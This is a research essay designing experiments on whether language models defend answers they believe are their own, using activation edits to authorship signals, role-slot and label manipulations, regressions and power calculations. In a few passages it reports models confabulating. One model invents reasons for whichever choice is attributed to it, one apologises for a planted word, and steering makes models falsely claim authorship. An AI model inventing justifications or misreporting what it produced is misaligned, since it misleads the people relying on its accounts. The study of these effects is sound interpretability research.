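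Removing the mark from the assistant's message made gpt-oss-20b give up the setter's role in 53 percent of games under one set of instructions and 36 percent under another. Adding the mark to the user's message made the model take that role in an additional 56 percent of games under the first set and 72 percent under the second. Every significant shift in every model was in the predicted direction.

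However, some edits did not affect how the model played. With thinking turned off, Qwen3.8-27B stopped claiming its messages after the signal was removed, but it still played the setter in every game. It may have recognised whose message it was from the header, which was not edited. An edit may therefore change what a model reports about authorship without changing other behaviour that depends on authorship.

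### Other information in the edited directions

The self-index follows the role the conversation assigns to a text, not who actually wrote it. Li and colleagues wrote all the texts themselves, so no model was recognizing its own output.

Whether a model wrote a text seems to have a separate effect on how the model processes it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens. Each of five chat models had lower entropy when reading its own replies than when reading other models' replies to the same prompts. In Llama-3.1-70B, placing a reply in the assistant's turn lowered the entropy further, whoever had written it. The base version of the model did not have lower entropy on the chat version's replies than on other models' replies.

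This trace could affect the keep rate even if the model is not defending its answer. If the model's next-word predictions are more certain after it reads its own text, it may repeat its most probable answer more often.

The eight directions may also contain more than authorship, because the researchers fitted them to every consistent difference between assistant and user messages. For example, user messages usually call for a response, and the two kinds of message are formatted differently. Qwen's template puts an empty reasoning block before each earlier assistant message. When Li and colleagues left it out, the rate of "you" without thinking fell from 79 to 10 percent, and the self-index disappeared from all but nine early layers. With thinking, the model still claimed 63 percent of its messages.

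Li and colleagues argue that formatting cannot explain the effect of installation, since a user message doesn't contain the block of extra formatting tokens. However, they copied the installed values from an assistant message that did contain the block, so the values could include information about it. Their test on the gpt-oss models is better evidence against the formatting explanation. They prevented all later tokens from reading the extra formatting tokens, and the models still claimed 61 and 94 percent of their messages as their own. Replacing the self-index then eliminated these claims.

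A signal of this kind can affect more than claims of authorship. The earlier paper *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) describes a direction in the model's activations that can be used to make it claim or deny having written a text. Pushing the activations along this direction could also make the model claim to be something it is not, or use itself as an example in unrelated replies.

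A model's answers about authorship can also change while its representation of the text stays the same. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a model gave an average probability of 0.85 to having written its own summaries and 0.16 to having written human ones. Steering it along a direction related to entropy raised both figures to about 0.99 or lowered both to about 0.05. Most of the effect came from activations outside the summary. An edit like this changes how likely the model is to claim authorship in general, so it provides little evidence about how the model marks a particular text.

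### Experiments close to the missing test

The self-index experiments tested whether a model recognizes a message as its own, but not whether it defends one, since the texts contained no answers to dispute and nobody challenged the model. To test defence, an experimenter would have to hold every token fixed, remove or install the mark on an earlier answer, challenge that answer and measure how often the model keeps it. No published experiment appears to have done all of this, but several have done part of it.

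*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the closest experiment. The experimenters showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind and inserted a random word as its reply. They then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Opus usually called the word an accident. It did so less often when they had added a representation of that word to its activations for the earlier sentence, as if it had already been thinking of the word. Sometimes it made up a reason for choosing it. Adding a representation of an unrelated word had less effect, and adding the matching one only after the reply did not have this effect.

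G. and Lindsey used a different method to change a model's apparent intention. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, then to report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. After the model had answered freely, they replaced its stored activations for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The model then tended to report a prefill, although it had written the answer itself. For each of the eight topics they tried, the replacement had this effect at some point in the reply.

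The same replacement also worked in reverse, making the model stop reporting a prefilled answer about haggis. Across the five topics tested, the probability of a report started between 56 and 99 percent. It fell to 16 percent for one topic and below 1 percent for the other four. The part of the edit that tracked entropy and surprise had no effect on the report, so the model seems to detect a prefill through a different mechanism from the one that lowers its entropy on its own text.

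Both experiments changed whether a model accepted some text as intended, but neither measured how often it abandoned an answer when given a reason to.

*Authority Bias in Language Models* measures effects on answers, but the claims it tests come from speakers other than the model. It compared activations for a wrong answer attributed to a verified source with those for the same answer attributed to a user. It removed what the two had in common and added the remaining difference to the activations at the words naming the speaker. In all three models tested, shifting the activations towards "user" made the wrong answer less likely and shifting them towards "source" made it more likely, with the prompt unchanged. The original prompts also differed in how confident the speaker sounded, so the edit may also have changed the speaker's apparent confidence.

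Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, both tested the effect of the assistant role and edited activations. They gave Llama-3.1-8B arguments from three other models for a wrong answer to a question it could answer correctly. It adopted the wrong answer 75.8 percent of the time when the arguments were in a user message, 97.8 percent when they were in its own earlier turns and 98.0 percent when they were in a tool's output. The arguments were therefore no more persuasive in the model's own turns than in the tool's output, although rates this close to 100 percent leave little room for a difference.

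In the user-message condition, they then replaced the model's activations with ones from a prompt without the arguments. From layer 18 onwards, this restored 96 percent of the lost probability of the right answer. But the replacement cancelled the arguments' entire influence, so the result does not show whether authorship contributed.

*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reports that, when a model judges summaries, adding a fitted direction to its activations can reduce its preference for its own. Favoring its own summary in a comparison is different from defending an answer when challenged.

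### Editing the mark before a challenge

The missing test could use the latitude exchange and a model such as gpt-oss-20b, in which both removal and installation affected the game. The model would answer b in its own turn, and an adviser would then pick a. The experimenter would run this conversation with the mark on "My answer is b" intact, with the mark removed and with the same edit along random directions:

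effect of the mark = [keep(intact) − keep(removed)] − [keep(intact) − keep(random edit)]

If the three keep rates were 60, 50 and 59 percent, the effect would be 10 − 1 = 9 points. Generic in-context consistency predicts no effect, because the answer's wording and position are unchanged. Ownership-specific defence predicts a positive effect, and a higher keep rate when the mark is installed on an answer in a user message. If the keep rate didn't rise in a model where installation is incomplete, that would be only weak evidence against ownership-specific defence.

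Li and colleagues replaced the values in both the message under test and the next message, which here would contain the challenge. The experimenter should edit only the message under test, because editing the challenge might change how the model reads the adviser. This narrower edit may keep most of the effect, because in the Qwen and gpt-oss models the self-index had most of its influence at the tokens that close the message.

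Removal also gives the assistant's message the values of a user message, so it adds the user role as well as removing the assistant role. Pan and colleagues found that most instruction-tuned models give more weight to what the user says than to what the assistant says. A model might therefore be less likely to abandon an answer that now looks like the user's, which could hide an ownership effect. Repeating the removal with values from a system message would help show whether the result depends on the replacement role.

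The model's confidence is another possible confound. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) studied the token immediately after an answer in Gemma 3 27B. A simple classifier trained on the activations at that token predicted better than the model's stated confidence whether the model would later call its answer wrong. Among wrong answers, the model changed 97 percent of those it had called wrong and 27 percent of those it had endorsed. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer, restoring the activations at this token brought back the model's ability to detect errors.

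The model's confidence signal lies close to the tokens where the self-index has most of its influence. An edit there might lower the keep rate by making the model less sure of b, regardless of who gave the answer. The experimenter can train a similar classifier to detect confidence and check that its output is the same before and after the edit. If the output changes, the experimenter can subtract the part of the eight directions that overlaps with the confidence signal and repeat the test. *Authority Bias in Language Models* used this kind of subtraction to keep its authority edits from altering the model's assistant persona.

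The experimenter would also need to ask the model, in a copy of each edited conversation, who gave the first answer. If the model still says it did, an unchanged keep rate is uninformative. Even if the model no longer claims the answer, an unchanged keep rate would be weak evidence against ownership, since Qwen3.8-27B stopped claiming its messages but kept acting as their author in the game. A stronger edit, with 64 directions per layer, would make a null result more persuasive, but its random control needs the same number of directions, because 64 random directions alone closed more than a third of the recognition gap in Qwen.

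## Combining the controls in one experiment

Each manipulation of ownership also changes something else, so no single one isolates the effect of ownership. A factorial experiment varies several features of the conversation independently and in combination, so the experimenter can estimate the effect of each with the others held constant.

Psychologists have used a small design of this kind to study how people treat their own opinions. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, describe an experiment by Harvey and Harries in which participants combined four forecasts. One of the four was either the participant's own earlier forecast or someone else's, and the experimenters labelled it as one or the other, truthfully or not. Participants gave this forecast less weight only when it was someone else's and was labelled as such.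 The label therefore affected only how they treated other people's forecasts, so an experimenter who had used only one kind of forecast would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

### Building the conversation

For a language model, each item would consist of a two-option question, an earlier answer with a short argument for it, a challenge that argues for the other option, and a final request. The model would give the earlier answer in a separate conversation, and the experimenter would use that answer in every version of the item, so any preference the model already had would affect all versions equally.

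The messages always come in the same order. A user message contains the question, and the earlier answer follows in a separate message. The last user message states who wrote the answer, presents the challenge and ends with "Which option is correct?" This wording makes sense whoever wrote the answer, unlike an invitation to change "your answer".

The experiment varies four features of the prompt. The earlier answer is either visible or replaced by a note that it has been removed. The answer or note appears in either the assistant's turn or a user message. The last message attributes the answer to the model, the user or another model, or names no author. The argument is either one the tested model wrote in reply to the question or one another model wrote for the same option, matched as closely as possible for probability and mistakes. That makes 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations but only 24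 different prompts, because when the argument is removed, the prompt is the same whoever wrote it.

Some of the combinations are more natural than others:

| Stated author | Answer in the assistant's turn | Answer in a user message |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Natural | Plausible, as a record of an earlier session |
| The user | Conflicts with the role slot | Natural |
| Another model | Conflicts with the role slot | Natural, as a quotation |
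| Nobody named | The slot implies the model | The slot implies the user |

If the prompt doesn't name an author, the role slot containing the answer still implies one. A sentence such as "There is no record of who wrote this answer" would be a better baseline, although the model may still infer the author from the slot.

Combinations in which the label and the slot conflict are worth keeping because they show which has more influence. But the model is more likely to reject the label in these cases, so the experimenter should report their results separately as well as including them in the average.

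Chat templates rule out other combinations. Putting the answer in a user message creates three user messages in a row, and Li and colleagues found that some templates merge consecutive turns, which would remove a message boundary in that condition only. Four of the templates they used also drop a system message that comes after a user message, so the system role is unsuitable as a third slot for those models. A tool message is not always available either. Gemma 3 has no tool role, so Chen and colleagues marked their tool condition as not applicable to it instead of reporting that the role had no effect.

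The answer and the final reply also need to be in separate turns. Khullar and colleagues could not insert another model's text into a reasoning model's current turn. The programming interfaces did not allow it, and the model's hidden reasoning about the inserted text would not have matched its reasoning about the rating.

### Equal accuracy and a check on authorship

Every version, including those with the answer removed, would contain the same sentence about reliability, such as "The author of this answer gets 76 percent of these questions right." The accuracy of the adviser who makes the challenge would also be fixed. The earlier Bayesian calculation showed that a model's own answer is less informative than someone else's even when both are equally accurate, so the remaining difference should favour the other model's answer.

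The experimenter could also vary the stated accuracy in a few extra trials, to check that it affects the keep rate. These trials would also allow the ownership effect to be expressed in points of stated accuracy. If raising an author's stated accuracy from 70 to 80 percent raises the keep rate by 4 points, an ownership effect of 2 points is about as large as the effect of 5 points of stated accuracy.

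In a copy of each conversation, the experimenter stops before the challenge and asks the model who wrote the answer. When Li and colleagues asked a similar question, they varied the order of the lettered options so that a preference for one letter would not be mistaken for a belief about authorship. This experiment would also need the option "Another model".

The question should not suggest that someone has tampered with the text. G. and Lindsey told their model there was a 50 percent chance that researchers had written the start of its response, and listed signs to look for. That suited a test of detection, but here it could make the model doubt answers it would otherwise accept as its own. In one of their wordings, Wang and colleagues only asked the model whether it wrote every word in its previous turns, which is closer to what this check needs.

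A model may also treat text it did not choose to write as its own. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), the experimenters secretly replaced the word "the" in models' answers while the models were still writing. After one change, Qwen2.5-72B wrote that there are seven days in a week, followed by "Rowboat", and then apologised: "I meant to say 'That's all!' instead of 'Rowboat.' My mistake!" This acceptance is useful in an experiment on ownership because it means a planted answer can count as the model's own.

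It is safer to analyse all the trials than only those in which the model accepts the stated author, because a model may more readily accept that it wrote an answer it agrees with, and it would also keep such answers more often. The difference in keep rates can then be divided by how much the label changed the model's reply about authorship. Suppose the model says that it wrote 90 percent of the answers described as its own and 30 percent of those described as another model's. The label has then changed the attribution in 60 percent of cases, so a 3-point difference in keep rates across all trials corresponds to a difference of 3 / 0.6 = 5 points among the answers whose attribution changed. This calculation assumes that the label affects the keep rate only by changing who the model thinks wrote the answer.

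### What each explanation predicts

The design allows four comparisons, each of which changes one feature and leaves the others alone. The table shows how each explanation expects the keep rate to change:

| Explanation | Another model's answer: visible rather than hidden | Assistant's turn rather than user message | Described as the model's own rather than another model's | Written by the tested model rather than another |
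|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same disposition | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| Generic in-context consistency | rises | no change | no change | no change |
| Familiar text | rises | no change | no change | rises |
| Assistant-role habit | depends on the slot | rises or falls | no change | no change |
| Reliability inference | rises | no change | no change or falls | no change if the arguments are equally good |
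| Ownership-specific defence | no change | rises if the slot implies authorship | rises | rises if the model recognises its text |

The comparison between labels most clearly separates ownership from the other explanations. Role habits and familiarity can also affect the keep rate when the slot or the text changes, but neither should affect it when only the stated author changes. The label's wording might still affect the keep rate, so the experimenter subtracts the difference that the same two labels make when the answer is hidden.

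Comparing each label with the sentence that says there is no record of the author would show whether the model defends its own answers or discounts other models' answers, which would not count as defence.

### The regression

A logistic regression can combine all the cells. It predicts the log-odds that the final answer to a question matches the earlier one:

log-odds of keeping = item + baseline(slot, label)
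+ S × [β_shown + β_slot A + β_own L_own + β_user L_user + β_none L_none + β_text T
+ β_own×slot L_own A + β_own×text L_own T]

The item term accounts for the model being surer of some answers than others. The baseline is a separate constant for each combination of slot and label, which the experimenter estimates from trials with the answer hidden. S is 1 when the answer is visible and 0 when it is hidden, so the terms in square brackets apply only to visible answers. A is +½ for the assistant's turn and −½ for a user message, and T is +½ for the tested model's text and −½ for another model's. Each L is 1 when its label is in use, and all three are 0 when the label names another model.

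The ownership coefficient, β_own, measures how much more a visible answer gains from being described as the model's own than as another model's, averaged over both slots and both origins. The last two coefficients show whether this gain depends on other signs of authorship. If β_own×text is positive, this gain is larger for text that the model wrote. Harvey and Harries found the reverse in people, where the label mattered only for other people's forecasts.

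Kumaran and colleagues also used a regression, in which showing Gemma its answer had a coefficient of −3.4 for whether Gemma changed it. But in that experiment the visible answer was always in Gemma's own turn and described as Gemma's. The coefficient therefore combines the effects that this design would separate into β_shown, β_slot and β_own.

### A large effect that mostly disappears

These invented keep rates show how much the controls can matter. For simplicity, the questions are all equally difficult, and it makes no difference which model wrote the argument.

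| | Described as the model's own | Described as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's turn, visible | 88% | 85% |
| User message, visible | 80% | 78% |
| Assistant's turn, hidden | 68% | 67% |
| User message, hidden | 66% | 66% |

Suppose a simpler experiment compares two conditions. In the first, the model's own answer appears in its own turn. In the second, a user message quotes an answer from another model "of unknown accuracy". The model keeps the answer in 88 percent of trials in the first condition and 70 percent in the second. The 18-point gap could arise because the model defends its own answers, but the conditions also differ in whose turn contains the answer and in whether its source is described as being of unknown accuracy.

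The full design shows where the gap comes from. Changing only the label in the assistant's turn lowers the keep rate from 88 to 85 percent. Moving the answer to a user message lowers it to 78 percent, and replacing the stated accuracy with "unknown" lowers it to 70. The label therefore accounts for 3 of the 18 points, the slot for 7 and the remark about accuracy for 8. One of the 3 points also appears when the model cannot see the answer, so it must come from the wording. The ownership effect is

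assistant's turn: (88 − 85) − (68 − 67) = 2 points
user message: (80 − 78) − (66 − 66) = 2 points

In log-odds, β_own is about 0.17, while the simpler experiment would have found a difference of 1.15.

### How many trials

To tell a keep rate of 85 percent from one of 90 percent, with an 80 percent chance of success at the usual 5 percent threshold, an experimenter needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 680

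independent trials in each condition. Asking the same questions in both conditions reduces this number, because a question that is easy in one is usually easy in the other. If the correlation between the two outcomes is 0.5, about 350 questions are enough. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, provides a formula for the independent case and a simulation for correlated questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also gives a sample-size formula, with standard errors for paired and grouped questions.

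Rewording a question does not produce an independent trial. Suppose an experimenter reaches 680 trials by asking 68 questions in ten wordings each, and the correlation between outcomes for the same question is 0.3. The variance of the average outcome is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as with independent trials, so the 680 trials give about as much precision as 184 independent ones. The solution is to use more questions, and to resample whole questions when calculating the margin of error. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, an experiment needs four times as many trials to reach the reported precision.

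The ownership effect in the example is much harder to detect than a simple difference between two rates, because it is smaller and its estimate combines the noise from eight cells. Detecting a 2-point effect would take about 7,100 independent trials in each cell, and a 5-point effect about 1,100. Pairing reduces the number of trials needed here too. With an open-weight model that replies with a single letter, the experimenter can also read the probability of each option directly instead of sampling one reply. This removes sampling noise and leaves only the variation between questions.

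With so many cells, some comparisons will look significant by chance, so the experimenter should name β_own as the main result before collecting data. Laddha and colleagues did something similar in their study of conflicting instructions. They explored the results for one family of models and wrote down their findings before calculating any measures for the other two.

### When there is no significant effect

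An experiment may be too small to detect an effect of ownership, so a result that is not statistically significant does not show that there is no effect. To claim that the effect is negligible, the experimenter has to decide in advance on an equivalence margin, the smallest effect that would matter. With a margin of 3 points, the experimenter can claim equivalence at the usual 5 percent threshold if the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −3 and +3.

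Suppose the estimated effect is 0.5 points. With a standard error of 2 points, the interval runs from −2.8 to 3.8, so the experiment shows neither an effect nor equivalence. With a standard error of 1 point, it runs from −1.1 to 2.1, which rules out any effect larger than the 3-point margin. Even a simple comparison of two conditions with keep rates of 85 percent needs about 2,400 independent trials per condition to establish equivalence within that margin.

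The choice of margin depends on how the result will be used. A developer who wants to know whether a model can review its own code might choose the smallest effect that would let through an unacceptable number of faulty changes. A researcher who wants to explain the gap between visible and hidden answers might choose a tenth of that gap. Either way, choosing the margin after seeing the interval would make the test meaningless.

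*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* combines equivalence tests with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to check that the method does not find a difference where there is none. In the ownership experiment, the null test could compare trials that attribute an answer to "Model K" with trials that attribute the same answer to "Model M". A difference in the keep rate would suggest that the measure responds to arbitrary changes in wording. The trials with different stated accuracies would test whether the measure can detect an effect when there is one. If even a large change in stated accuracy did not affect the keep rate, failing to find an ownership effect would be only weak evidence that there is none.

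### Distinguishing defence from persistence

A higher keep rate shows that a model persists with its answer, but the model may have good reasons to do so. The yield rate and the correction rate help to separate defence from better judgement. These invented figures show two ways in which the own-answer label could change them:

| | Right answers given up after wrong advice | Wrong answers put right after correct advice | Overall keep rate |
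|---|---|---|---|
| Described as another model's | 20% | 60% | 70% |
| Described as own, with defence | 15% | 50% | 77% |
| Described as own, with better judgement | 15% | 65% | 73% |

The overall rates assume that 76 percent of the earlier answers are right. The keep rate and resistance to wrong advice rise in both cases. Only the correction rate distinguishes the two cases, because a model that defends its answers also keeps its wrong ones. An experiment that challenges only correct answers, like the one by Nikeghbal and colleagues, cannot show this difference.

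Lower rates of yielding and correction could still come from inertia. A model that is only continuing the text might repeat its earlier answer without addressing the challenge. Defence in the ordinary sense involves responding to the challenge, such as by giving new arguments for the answer or finding fault with the objection.

A model's new arguments for its answer are hard to interpret. When models in Nikeghbal and colleagues' study kept their answers, their replies averaged about 1,800 characters, compared with 1,150 when they switched, and contained more phrases such as "I disagree" and "I maintain". But the answers were correct and the arguments against them were bad, so a longer defence was appropriate. It is more useful to compare two labels on the same wrong answer, measuring the share of all trials in which the model both keeps the answer and gives a reason that was not in the original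 argument. Looking only at trials in which the model kept its answer could mislead, because the label may change which answers it keeps.

A model may give new arguments for an answer without being attached to it. In one of Wu's pilot trials, DeepSeek-V3 chose reply B and called reply A "unhelpful and repetitive". When told that it had preferred A, it praised A for directly addressing the user's request and criticised B for introducing a confusing tangent. The model apparently produced reasons for whichever choice the conversation attributed to it. This behaviour would still be ownership-specific if the model defended choices attributed to it more often than identical choices attributed to someone else.

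### Returning people's own arguments to them

The other sign of defence is that a model judges an objection more harshly when the objection is aimed at its own answer. A psychology experiment provides a design for testing this. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) asked 237 people to solve five logic problems and explain their answers. The participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer alongside a different answer and argument from "another participant", and could change their minds.

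For one problem, the researchers secretly presented each participant's real answer and argument as someone else's, and told the participant that they had given a different answer. When the researchers later described the trick, 53 percent of participants said they had noticed it. Of those who had not, 56 percent rejected their own argument. They rejected 66 percent of their arguments for invalid answers and 41 percent of those for valid ones.

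People might reason better just because they are seeing a problem for the second time. To control for this, a second experiment had 174 participants give a quick answer first, then see the problem again when they wrote their argument. While writing, they changed 17 percent of their invalid answers and 13 percent of their valid ones. The difference was not significant, so writing the argument did little to expose mistakes. When participants saw the same arguments presented as someone else's, those who did not notice the swap rejected 58 percent of them (69 percent of those for invalid answers and 43 percent of those for valid ones).

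Trouche and colleagues conclude that reasoning is selectively lazy, meaning that people examine other people's arguments more carefully than their own. The extra scrutiny also made them better at telling good arguments from bad. Being critical of objections is therefore defensive only when someone rejects sound objections along with poor ones.

However, the swap changed both the argument's apparent author and whether the participant agreed with its conclusion. Participants who read their own argument as someone else's also believed they had given a different answer, so the argument now contradicted them. They may have examined it more closely because they disagreed with its conclusion, regardless of who they thought had written it. Trouche and colleagues describe agreement with the conclusion as the more general explanation.

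The main results also exclude the participants who noticed the swap. In the first experiment, 64 percent of those with a correct answer noticed it, compared with 41 percent of those with a wrong answer. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* therefore suggests that some of the remaining participants may not have been paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. The same difficulty would arise with language models if the experimenter discarded every trial in which the model rejected the claim about who wrote the answer.

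A version for language models can separate authorship from disagreement. The model reads an answer and an objection to it from an unnamed reviewer, then lists any flaws in the objection and rates how sound it is. Only the label on the answer changes, so the model has the same reasons to agree or disagree with the objection each time. Half of the objections are sound and half contain a known error. These are invented average ratings out of 10:

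| | Sound objection | Flawed objection |
|---|---|---|
| To an answer described as another model's | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| To an answer described as own, with defence | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| To an answer described as own, with closer reading | 8.0 | 3.5 |

A model that is defending its own answer marks down every objection to that answer by 1.5 points, while a model that is only reading more closely marks down just the flawed ones. The evidence for defence would be strongest if the model also invented flaws in sound objections more often when they were aimed at its own answer.

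### Whether ownership is more than role and wording

One might object that this design looks for an effect that cannot exist. A language model can identify an answer as its own only from the role tokens, the statement about the author and the style of the text. If ownership consists of nothing else, an experimenter who holds role and wording equal also removes ownership. Chen and colleagues lean towards this view when they attribute the failure of self-correction to the chat template.

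The design tests whether different signs of authorship have a common effect. It does not look for an ownership effect that remains after every sign of authorship is removed, and the objection is right that ownership cannot be such a remainder. A role token and a sentence saying "you wrote this" have almost nothing in common except what they imply about the author. If each makes the model keep its answer more often, and has a larger effect the more it changes the model's reply about who wrote the answer, the simplest explanation is that both work through some representation of authorship.

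People, too, depend partly on outside signs to know which opinions are theirs. In the 2018 experiments, Trouche and colleagues asked participants to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them their estimates again with another person's as advice. They measured how far participants moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − initial estimate| / |advice − initial estimate|

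A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 0.5 means they weighted both numbers equally. For some countries, the "initial estimate" was false and the "advice" was the participant's real estimate. In the second experiment, participants who did not notice this gave the advice a weight of only 0.26, compared with 0.20 for genuine advice. They favoured the false estimate over their real one because the experimenters had told them the false one was theirs.

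The human preference depends on a label, which shows that an effect can depend on the stated author and still come from believing that something is one's own. The comparison with language models is limited because people can also remember their answers, and some participants reported noticing the swap.

There is also evidence that role tokens alone do not give a model a self-index, an internal mark of which messages are its own. Li and colleagues found no self-index in 12 of their 25 models, although all 25 had learned a template that labels the assistant's turns. Extra formatting around the assistant's messages does not explain the difference, because phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B had a self-index without it. The self-index therefore depends on what a model has learned to do with the role tokens. Editing it before a challenge, as in the test proposed earlier, would change apparent authorship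 without changing the text.

When the evidence comes from a single phrase, its wording could well explain the result. Chen and colleagues rewrote their instruction to check for errors in five ways, and the benefit of presenting a claim as a memory entry ranged from 6.7 to 53.3 percentage points. An ownership experiment should therefore use several labels with few words in common, such as "you wrote this", "this is your earlier answer" and "the reply came from the same model that is reading it". If only one label raises the keep rate, the effect comes from that phrase. If no label raises it and only placing the answer in the assistant's turn makes a difference, a role habit explains the results without ownership.
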